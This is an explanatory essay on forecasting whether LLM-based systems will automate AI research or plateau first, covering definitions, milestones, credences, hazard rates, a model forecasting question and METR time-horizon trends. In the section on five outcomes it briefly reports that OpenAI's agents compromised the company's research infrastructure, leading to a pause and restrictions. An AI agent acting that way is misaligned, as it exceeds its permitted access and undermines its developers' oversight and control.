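# How to forecast whether large language models alone will automate AI research, and how likely they are to plateau first

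## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks trained first to predict text and then, through feedback and reinforcement learning, to answer questions and carry out tasks. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI already use them to help build the next generation of models. The forecasting problem is whether and when systems built from LLMs will fully automate AI research, or whether they will plateau first.

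In December 2026, well-informed people give very different answers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is near one end of the range. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that they all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows things down. They mean, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

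At the other end are people who say "never", though not all about the same thing. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins argues that frontier scientists have to work as a community to invent new language for problems nobody foresaw. He concludes that an AI with no involvement with practising scientists could never make a genuine discovery. Collins makes an exception for "closed" spaces, where the data are clean or the rules fixed, such as chess and mathematics. Much AI research might belong there too, since it is done on computers and often produces a score.

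Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. He estimates that nearly all the public text on the internet comes to about 100 terabytes, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through the eyes alone (16,000 waking hours at two megabytes a second), as Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news site DoNews. Even if LeCun is right, this would rule out language models alone automating AI research only if that research needs the understanding of the physical world that text leaves out, which is not obvious.

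Many people's forecasts fall between the two extremes. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people are overreacting. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (May 2026) put the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman engineers within a few years, but not to become very different in nature from today's models.

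Lambert's view shows why "plateau" is ambiguous. LLM-based systems might keep improving at some things for decades and still count as having plateaued for this forecast, if they never become able to take over AI research.

### How a language model becomes an agent

An LLM starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which set how strongly the network's units affect one another. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed it text split into tokens, each about a word long. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. It repeats this trillions of times. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds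 of thousands of specialised chips.

The result, a base model, continues text plausibly but is not yet much use as an assistant. Given a question, it may well produce more questions. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage called post-training. They may train it to imitate good examples, or have people judge its answers and use reinforcement learning to make the kind of answer people prefer more likely. For mathematics and programming, they can often replace the human judges with a program that checks the model's answer or runs its code, and training then strengthens whatever led to a success. This last method has driven much of the recent progress. It requires tasks with checkable answers, which is one reason to suspect that models will do better on those tasks than on others.

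Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before answering. A longer chain uses more computing power when the model is used, but it usually gives a better result on hard problems.

Developers turn the model into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary software called scaffolding. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, and the software runs it and returns the output, such as an error message. The model reads the output and writes the next command. This loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or somebody stops it. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, and it can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so agents on long jobs keep notes in files and reread them later. One agent can also direct others, as in the coding products Clark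 describes, where a single agent supervises several specialised ones.

The model, its tools, its stored notes and its copies together count as one LLM-based system. An argument that a bare text predictor could never do research may be correct and still leave open whether the whole system could.

### The work that makes up AI research

Nobody has a complete list of what AI researchers do, but *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers a useful first division. It splits the work between two jobs, though in practice people do some of both. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and collect data.

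An invented project shows how the parts of AI research fit together. A team suspects that adding worked proofs to a model's training data would make it better at programming, and chooses to test this over fifty other ideas. The team writes code to prepare the data, trains a dozen small models with different numbers of proofs, and watches for failures. The smallest models improve, but the middle-sized ones do not. That could be a bug, noise, or a real effect that fades with size, and telling which takes a separate skill. Finally, the team decides whether to spend a large block of computing time on a bigger test, try a variation, or drop the idea.

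Toner and colleagues rank these activities roughly by how hard they look to automate. Software and hardware engineering looks easiest, followed by conducting experiments, then ideation, then strategy and leadership. As of January 2026, they knew of no benchmark for the last two. They also point out that AI cannot fully automate the research until it can handle strategy and leadership, and that signs of progress there may not appear until shortly before full automation.

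Clark thinks paradigm-shifting ideas matter less than researchers like to believe. In Clark's account, such an idea turns up every so often (the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, was one), but the field mostly advances by repeating a loop. People take a system that works, make some part of it bigger, see what breaks, find the engineering fix and scale it up again. On this view, an uncreative AI could run that loop, though more slowly than one with ideas of its own. Lambert partly agrees, and thinks it reasonable that within two or three years AI will automate pre-training research for the current class of models, at least the choice of architecture and data. But Lambert disagrees about what follows, because easier experiments do not by themselves supply the good ideas needed to change the models fundamentally. This difference accounts for much of the disagreement about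 when AI research will be automated.

People care so much about automating AI research because it produces better AI. If AI systems could do the research, each improvement could make the next one come faster. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". Toner and colleagues also describe a "fizzle", in which AI automates more and more of the work, but each improvement gets harder to find and capabilities level off. Participants in their workshop broadly agreed that the extreme scenarios are possible and worth preparing for, though they agreed on little else about them. Even a milder speed-up would leave people less time to react to each new capability, and they would understand less about how new systems were developed because AI would be doing more of the research.

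### Putting numbers on beliefs

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. For example, Clark gives a credence of 60% or more to AI research with no human involved by the end of 2028. Odds express the same information as the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't, so a credence of 60% is odds of 60 to 40, or 3 to 2, in favor.

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Clark did not expect the event in 2026, so nearly all of the 60% belongs to 2027 and 2028. Clark gives no split between the two years; if, purely as an illustration, both have the same hazard rate, it is about 37%. The chance of getting through both years without the event is then 0.63 × 0.63, which is 0.40. (The two 37% figures do not add up to 74%, because the second applies only if 2027 has passed without the event.)

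A constant hazard rate makes an event practically certain over enough years, so using one alone effectively rules out a plateau. It therefore helps to separate two beliefs: whether LLM-based systems can automate AI research at all, and how quickly they will if they can. With invented numbers, a 70% credence that they can and a 37% annual hazard rate if so give about a 26% chance of automation in the first year. The total probability never exceeds 70%, however many years pass.

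The last term, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Forecasters update by multiplying their odds by this ratio. For example, someone might put the odds that automation is coming by 2028 at 3 to 2, then learn of a result that is twice as probable if it is coming by then as if it is not. Their odds become 6 to 2, a credence of 75%. A result three times as probable if automation is not coming by then would instead lower the odds from 3 to 2 down to 3 to 6, a credence of 33%.

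The arithmetic is easy, but people disagree about which ratio to use. Toner and colleagues found that participants with strong views fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting slower progress and then a plateau, and that each side could explain away the other's evidence. For example, models at the time were bad at operating a mouse and keyboard. One side saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while the other blamed clumsy software tools and expected better ones to fix the problem. If both sides would have expected the failure about equally, its likelihood ratio is near 1 and nobody's odds should move much, however striking the failure is. It is safer to write down the ratio before seeing the result.

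### What models can and cannot do in December 2026

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues published a table of things that most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do, including solving mathematics and science problems that need novel insight. In November Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A list of missing abilities can go out of date within months, so an old list is weak evidence for a plateau.

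Language models have done well on pieces of AI research where a number measures success. Clark cites a test in which Anthropic has its models make the training code for a small language model run as fast as possible. The average speed-up was 2.9 times in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up. Results were weaker on PostTrainBench, a more open-ended test in which an AI system post-trains a small base model and the result is compared with the versions that professional researchers released. In April the best systems scored 25% to 28%, while the human versions scored 51%. Developers have released several stronger models since then, so these figures are already old.

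One of them is Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026), the non-profit evaluator that wrote the report on Anthropic, tested the model before release and judged it substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this judgment mainly on one model-training task and on what Anthropic told it.

Models do less well at ordinary office work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research institute Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from the institute's own work. None met the institute's standard for an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index of general capability. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, the blogger Linch (2026) similarly notes that models solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but cannot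 yet run a medium-sized internet business on their own. Linch infers from the speed-up at Anthropic that AI research must be closer to mathematics than to running a business. That may be right, although fast engineering could produce a good part of a speed-up even if people still make all the research choices.

On 23 September, METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. Better tests may be hard to develop. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure.

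## Writing a question that can be settled

In the question "Will LLMs alone automate AI research, or plateau first?", the terms "LLMs alone", "automate AI research" and "plateau" can each mean several things. Two people who expect the same events could answer 80% and 20% because they define these terms differently. Forecasters therefore need to agree on definitions before they choose probabilities, and someone must be able to check later whether those definitions were met.

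### What counts as "LLMs alone"

The narrowest definition of an LLM is a network trained only to continue text. Nobody does serious research with such a network, so a forecast about it would be easy to make but useless.

The question's definition of an LLM clearly has to include reinforcement learning. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that LLMs will ever become powerful enough to take over the world. In 2026 a reader complained of having to work out, every time, whether those doubts extended to LLMs with enormous amounts of reinforcement learning. They did, and Byrnes answered that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is now so much a part of LLMs that anyone discussing their future must mean to include it, along with more data and bigger networks. Byrnes thinks that LeCun and other well-known sceptics also doubt LLMs in this broad sense, so including it doesn't misrepresent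 their views.

External memory and teams of agents count too, as parts of an LLM-based system.

Systems with changed architectures are harder to classify. Developers alter their networks' designs all the time, and if every change counted as a new method, the question would already be settled against LLMs. It works better to classify a system by how it learned. A system can count as LLM-based if the network doing most of the research first learned to predict text and then learned the rest through feedback and reinforcement learning, whatever its architecture. A network that learned mainly from video, or from acting in a simulated world, would not count even if it could hold a conversation.

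The model question at the end of this section counts a network as an LLM even if its weights keep changing after release as it learns on the job, provided that it keeps learning by the same kinds of training. Sceptics could fairly call this a new method, since they often list it among the abilities LLMs lack. But developers might achieve it with a modest change to existing models, and it would be odd to treat that change as a failure of LLMs if it let them automate AI research. Anyone who disagrees can separately forecast a narrower version that excludes such networks.

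LLMs might also invent their own successor. Suppose LLM-based systems take over AI research in 2029 and a year later invent something better that is not an LLM. Then LLMs did automate AI research, because the question is who does the research. If people instead invent the new method, with LLMs writing the code, and only the new method can do the research without people, then LLMs helped but did not automate it. Byrnes expects something like this, with LLMs about as useful to the inventors as good software libraries are today. Others think a clumsy LLM-based system might be just good enough to develop a better design by itself within a year or two. Most mixed cases can be settled by checking whether an LLM-based system reached the milestone before the new method did.

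### Five milestones, from easiest to hardest

People use "automating AI research" to mean at least five different milestones. The definitions below come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Clark, and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

| Milestone | What has to be true | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
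| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | AI carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Direct the work, set priorities, judge ideas and results |
| Doubled progress due to AI (Anthropic) | AI improves twice as fast as it did before AI contributed much to the research, plausibly because of automation | Possibly a great deal, since only the speed matters |
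| Research with no human involved (Clark) | A frontier model can train its own successor | Nothing in the making of the successor |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR (AI Futures Project) | AI alone does research as well as a team made up entirely of the best human researchers, working without AI | They may still add something, but the company could manage without them |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | AI matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of mental work | Mostly physical work |

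OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached the first of these, but its own figures show that the "intern" still needs direction. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

"Doubled progress" is easy to misread. Anthropic (2026) rewrote its definition in April because readers could take the old one to mean doubling researchers' productivity, when the company meant doubling the rate at which AI improves, which is much harder. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in an ordinary year, for a 9-fold improvement overall. A year of doubled progress fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, algorithms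 have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that researchers would have to speed up more than threefold, because they also need computing power to test their ideas.

Anthropic would also consider its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. This is a far higher bar than doubled progress. It is close to SAR, except that the comparison is with Anthropic's actual staff rather than a team of the world's best. A forecast about "Anthropic's threshold" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which of the two conditions it covers.

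Clark describes the third milestone at the start of the essay as an AI system that "could plausibly" build its own successor, and near the end as a frontier model that "is able to" train one. A system might satisfy the first wording for years without anyone testing whether it satisfies the second. Clark also expects an earlier proof of concept with a smaller, cheaper model, and under a carelessly worded question, that might count as success. Under either wording, this milestone looks easier than SAR, because a system could produce a successor by scaling up the existing recipe and fixing whatever broke, without having the judgement of the best researchers.

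The AI Futures Project gives SAR the most exact definition. Originally, a SAR had to match a company's best researchers while running 30 times as fast and in 30 times the numbers. Since December 2025 it has only had to match their productivity, so older SAR forecasts may refer to something much harder. The newer definition also sets limits on computing power that outsiders cannot check. The AI may use only 1% of the company's supply for research judgement, and it must be able to replace all the company's programmers using 5%.

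The group also writes that a SAR makes all human researchers "obsolete", which is a stronger claim than its test supports. The test compares AI alone with people alone, so AI could pass even if people and AI together still did better than either, as happened for some years in chess. In that case, a company with a SAR might sensibly keep its human researchers.

TED-AI is harder because it covers abilities that AI research may not need. In the detailed version, the system must be able to automate 95% of the jobs that Americans can do remotely, after three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources. An AI could be a superb researcher and still fail this test because it was bad at reading images or negotiating contracts. TED-AI is therefore the wrong milestone for a question about AI research, though it is still worth forecasting.

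Clark's milestone could come before Anthropic's if a slow, uncreative system built its own successor without doubling the rate of progress.

### How wording alone creates uncertainty

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists FutureSearch among the startups whose AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human ones on traditional questions. FutureSearch was forecasting whether OpenAI would reach its "intern" goal, and it put the probability at only 43% even after OpenAI announced that it had. The system had to be "autonomous", and the main doubt was about whether the one OpenAI had announced would qualify, not about what OpenAI had built.

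OpenAI had changed the wording of its goal. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of an "intern-level" research assistant, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. In the spring, The Decoder described the planned system as an "autonomous AI research intern" that could take on tasks lasting a few days, and Hvylya, summarising an interview with OpenAI's chief scientist, reported that it would handle small research problems "by itself". In the September wording, the tasks still lasted a few days but were "well-defined", and the system did them "under human direction". A question written in the spring would naturally have used the earlier, stricter wording.

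Such wording can hide most of what forecasters believe. Suppose one person gives a 90% chance that a useful automated intern will exist by some date, and another gives 50%. Both think that, if it exists, there is a 40% chance that whoever settles the question will accept it as "autonomous". Their forecasts are then 36% and 20%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 16, and someone who saw only these forecasts would conclude that both people doubt the technology.

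Replacing the vague word with a number can still leave the question hard to settle. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In November Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted evidence, concluded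 the same week that Anthropic had already met it.

A forecast about the future of AI should not depend on the difference between 1.97 and 2. Someone also has to decide the outcome, and under Anthropic's policy that is Anthropic. Outsiders saw little of the best evidence, and METR, which had access to it, found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. To write a good question, a forecaster has to name a judge and state how sure the judge must be.

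A company's own declaration is the easiest thing to check. For instance, Google DeepMind publishes whether each new model has reached the company's alert levels for automating and accelerating machine-learning research, and FutureSearch notes that the entries for Gemini 4 Argon read "not reached". A question about when those entries will change would be simple to settle, but the answer would depend partly on what Google DeepMind chooses to announce.

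### What "plateau" should mean

In 2023 Byrnes wrote a post about AI risk from the point of view of somebody who expects LLMs to plateau. In a note added in June 2026, Byrnes stood by the argument but regretted the word "plateau". Byrnes had meant that LLMs might or might not keep getting better at some things, but would always be bad at certain others that matter a great deal. The note compares them to chess engines. The 2026 version of Stockfish, a leading engine, easily beats the 2024 version, which easily beats the 2023 version. Chess engines don't seem to have plateaued, but they are not going to take over the world.

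Byrnes does see a way to defend the word "plateau". If a test is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, a chess engine's score will level off at 50% however much its chess improves. So whether LLMs plateau depends on the test, and for this forecast the test is whether they can take over AI research. A flat score on another benchmark does not prove a plateau if it measures something research does not need.

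The definition also has to account for two reasons LLMs might stall. They might lack some ability that no affordable amount of training can supply. Or the method might be sound, but companies could run short of chips, electricity or money before training a good enough model. Some sceptics call the first hitting a wall and the second running out of fuel. The difference matters because shortages can ease. If better chips in the 2030s let LLMs automate AI research, progress will only have been delayed, and anyone who had announced a plateau will have been wrong.

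### Five outcomes

By any set date, the future will fall into one of five groups.

1. An LLM-based system reaches the milestone by the date, before any other kind of AI does.
2. Another method gets there first, by the date. LLMs may have helped people to invent it.
3. Nothing reaches the milestone by the date, but LLM-based systems do so later. They were adequate but late.
4. Nothing reaches it by the date, and LLM-based systems never do. This is the plateau.
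5. Nothing reaches it by the date, and a deliberate slowdown or an outside shock, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips, took away much of the time or computing power that developers would have had.

To keep the groups from overlapping, an outcome that fits the fifth group and also the third or fourth counts only in the fifth. If LLMs succeed despite a slowdown, the outcome still counts in the first.

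The five credences have to add up to 100%, which guards against treating everything short of success as a plateau. Someone might give the outcomes, in order, 40%, 5%, 25%, 15% and 15% (invented numbers). This person thinks LLMs will probably miss the date but gives a plateau only a 15% chance. The list also helps in comparing forecasts that make different assumptions. Lifland and colleagues, for example, assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If none of the 40% involves a slowdown or shock, the same person would answer 40 ÷ 85, or 47%, when asked to assume that neither happens.

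Clark thinks that if no AI can train its own successor by the end of 2028, that will have revealed a fundamental deficiency in the current approach, and people will have to invent something new. That would be a reasonable guess if progress had visibly stalled by then, but not if models were still improving fast and seemed a year away from training their successors, or if governments had halted training in 2027.

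The fifth outcome should require a large slowdown, or people who miss their forecasts will be able to blame almost anything. A pause in one project, or even at one company, may delay the field very little. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it placed further restrictions on its Astra model. Over the next week the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models used about 85% of the freed computing power.

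The third and fourth outcomes are the hardest to tell apart, because on the set date a method that is two years late looks the same as one that will never arrive. A practical solution is to score them at a second, much later date. If another method takes over AI research in the meantime, companies will probably stop improving LLMs, and nobody will find out whether LLMs would eventually have automated AI research. In that case, it is fair to add each forecaster's probabilities for the two outcomes and score the sum.

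### A model question

*By 31 December 2030, will an LLM-based system be able to do the AI research of a leading company, with no human researchers, at least as well as a team of the world's best human researchers could do it without AI?*

This defines SAR in terms an outsider has some hope of judging. SAR is the point at which people stop being necessary for AI research, and it does not depend on unrelated abilities. Another forecaster might reasonably choose different numbers for the rules.

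1. A leading company is one of the five whose best models score highest on Epoch AI's index of general capability.
2. The question is about what the system can do, not how the company uses it. People may still set the company's aims, approve spending and stop the system for safety reasons. If the work would suffer without people to choose experiments, interpret results or repair code, the answer is no.
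3. Running the system, apart from the experiments themselves, may cost up to five times what the company spends on its human research staff. This borrows Anthropic's factor of five and replaces the AI Futures Project's limits on computing power.
4. The system counts as LLM-based if the network doing most of the research first learned to predict text and then learned through feedback and reinforcement learning. Tools, stored notes, teams of copies, new architectures and weights that change during use are all allowed.
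5. Three judges, named in advance and with no financial stake in any AI company, decide by 30 June 2031. The answer is yes if at least two of them think it more likely than not that such a system existed by the deadline.
6. A company's announcement is not enough, and neither is a benchmark score. Good evidence would be three months in which AI did all the research on a new frontier model without a loss of pace, confirmed by an outside evaluator with access to the company's records. If the company redacts the details, the judges may rely on the evaluator's published conclusion.
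7. If the answer is no, the judges first ask whether another kind of AI met the same standard by the deadline. If none did, they ask whether a slowdown or shock stopped at least three of the five leading companies from training more capable models for a total of six months, or halved their computing power for a year.
8. If neither happened, the outcome stays open between "late" and "plateau" until 31 December 2040. It counts as late if an LLM-based system meets the standard by then, and as a plateau if no AI does. If another method gets there first, the judges leave the two outcomes combined.

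Forecasters can also ask the same question with earlier deadlines, such as the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. They would then have results to learn from well before 2031, and the 2027 version would directly test the prediction that Lifland and colleagues made in November.

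## Finding a starting probability from history and trends

A forecaster needs a starting estimate before weighing arguments about what LLMs lack. One way to get it is to count how often AI's main method has changed, which mainly helps in judging whether something else will overtake LLMs. Another is to extend the trend in a measure of what models can do, which is useful mainly for estimating how soon LLMs themselves might automate AI research.

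### Counting changes of method

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the discoveries that led to today's LLMs. They are neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer and the LLM in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024.

Dividing the number of changes by the number of years gives a yearly rate. If changes arrive at random and the rate stays the same, the chance of at least one more in a coming period is:

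1 − exp(−rate × years)

The term exp(−rate × years) is the chance that no change arrives. Three changes came in the 16 years from 2010 to 2026, so the rate is 3 ÷ 16, or 0.1875 a year. Over the four years to the end of 2030, rate × years is 0.75, which gives a 53% chance of at least one change. Counting only the 2017 change lowers the rate to 0.0625 and the chance to 22%.

| Changes counted | Period | Chance of another within four years |
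|---|---|---|
| 2017, 2022 and 2024 | 16 years | 53% |
| 2022 and 2024 only | 16 years | 39% |
| 2017 only | 16 years | 22% |
| All five after the 1950s | about 70 years | 25% |

The result depends on which changes we count, and the question determines which ones we should count. Under the rules of the model question, chatbots trained on feedback and models that reason in a chain of thought are still LLMs. Another change of that size would make LLMs more likely to automate AI research. The 53% therefore mostly supports the case for LLMs, although someone could also quote it to argue that they are about to be replaced. Only the 2017 change resembles one that would let another method automate AI research first.

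Even 22% is too high for that outcome, because people would have to both invent the method and develop it far enough to do the research by the end of 2030. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but according to the essay, most of that time was spent scaling up, and companies already have the chips. If development took two years, the invention would have to come by the end of 2028, and the chance would fall to 12%. The new method would also have to reach the milestone before LLMs do.

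The essay uses a different rule, Lindy's Law, under which something has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. The chance that it ends within a given number of years is then years ÷ (years + age). LLMs are nine years old, so the chance of something equally revolutionary is 25% within three years and 31% within four. The chance of something as big as deep learning, which is 16 years old, is 20% within four years.

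None of these figures deserves much trust, because they rest on so few events. With one event in 16 years, the usual 95% interval for the chance of another within four years runs from under 1% to 75%. The list was also made in hindsight, so it includes only steps that led to LLMs and leaves out all the ideas that researchers expected to change the field but that didn't.

The essay goes on to argue that a plateau in LLMs would barely delay AI, because companies would spend a few months trying new methods they already have, find one that works, and continue from where LLMs stopped. That may happen, but the essay's own dates include a 43-year gap between networks with several layers and modern deep learning. The search for new methods now has far more people and money, which is a good reason to expect a shorter gap, but not one of only a few months. The argument is also about AI in general,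 not LLMs alone.

### The record of plateau predictions

People have been predicting a plateau for years, usually too vaguely to score. In early 2024, for example, people often said that pre-training was hitting a wall. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI dates the start of a faster trend in its capabilities index to the same months. But pre-training may really have slowed while other kinds of training took over, in which case people's mistake was to conclude that overall progress would plateau.

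Some sceptics made checkable predictions, and at least one was right. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 reached a time horizon of 25 minutes at an 80% success rate, meaning that it could complete tasks that take a person that long about four times in five. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, had a curve that reached four hours by the end of the year. In the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a commenter called β-redex could not see how any model would achieve eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. The commenter was right, as even Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached only about an hour on Todd's figures.

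Optimistic forecasts have also been wrong. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably compelling arguments that by August 2025 models might complete eight-hour tasks half the time. GPT-5 achieved that success rate on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes.

The most detailed plateau prediction can't be judged for another year. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, written in 2025, Lunt predicted that by the end of 2027 people would broadly acknowledge that LLMs were plateauing. Lunt also predicted that AI would not have fully automated AI research, would not outperform most AI researchers or programmers, and would produce no important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident". Lunt distinguishes shallow thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, from deep thinking, in which people unconsciously connect distant ideas, and thinks LLMs are built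 for the shallow kind. GPT-3 passes each token through 96 layers, which limits how many steps it can take before it produces a word. Writing out a chain of thought allows more steps, but Lunt regards this as a hack that squeezes rich intermediate work into a few words.

Events in 2026 disproved Lunt's claim about breakthroughs. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that in August an unreleased version of Claude proved that the Riemann hypothesis holds for more than 66% of the cases it covers, up from a previous best of about 42%. A proof of the whole hypothesis followed in November. Lunt's other claims may still come true, but the claim about breakthroughs followed directly from the theory of deep thinking, so its failure also counts against the theory.

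Failed predictions of a plateau are only weak evidence that no plateau is coming. If LLMs are going to stall in 2029, everyone who predicted an earlier stall will have been wrong, just as they will have been if LLMs never stall. Because the failures are probable either way, the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Suppose, as an invented example, that LLMs are equally likely to automate AI research or to stall first, and that a stall is equally likely at each of ten levels below automation. Once models have passed four of those levels, six of the ten ways to stall remain, and the chance of a stall falls from 50% to about 38%. The drop comes from the models' progress, and it would be the same whether two people or two thousand had predicted a stall at the levels already passed.

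The record justifies distrusting old lists of abilities that models lack. Gusev and Bernal Neira observe that since 2019 newer models have overcome measured limitations within months, but caution that the trend could still stop. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that too few of the field's forecasts have been settled to judge forecasters properly by their past accuracy.

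### How METR measures time horizons

Forecasters who prefer trends usually start with METR's time horizons. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR ignores how long the model takes, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

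Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe the procedure in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. By early 2026 METR had 228 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, each scored by a program. Software engineers typically make a total of about four timed attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. Each model then attempts the tasks several times.

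METR next fits a curve to each model's results. The formula that METR (2026) gives in a March note on its modelling assumptions amounts to this:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

In this formula t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, 80% of 15-minute tasks and 25% of three-hour tasks. With a smaller β, the 80% horizon is a smaller fraction of the 50% horizon.

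Finally, METR plots each horizon against the model's release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't build in exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

They do dispute whether all doublings are equally hard. When they estimated how hard each task was for AI, they found that difficulty barely increased between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Models crossed the easier range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour, so some of the growth in those years was easy to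 achieve. But over the next nine months the best horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320, a doubling time of less than four months, and all of that growth was above the easier range.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no known scale of AI capability has equal units like those on a thermometer, so whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" can depend on the measure. This is a good reason not to treat the plot as a measure of intelligence, but a forecaster can still use it to predict which tasks models will complete, if those tasks resemble METR's.

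### How fast the horizon has grown

METR first reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it added tasks, fixed or removed flawed ones, and remeasured 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the results, with confidence intervals in brackets where it gives them.

| Models released | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
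|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using old figures for the earliest models |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

If horizons double every 196 days, they grow three- to fourfold in a year, compared with about 7-fold if they double every 131 days and about 17-fold if they double every 89. Changing the tasks also changed the trend, raising GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowering that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

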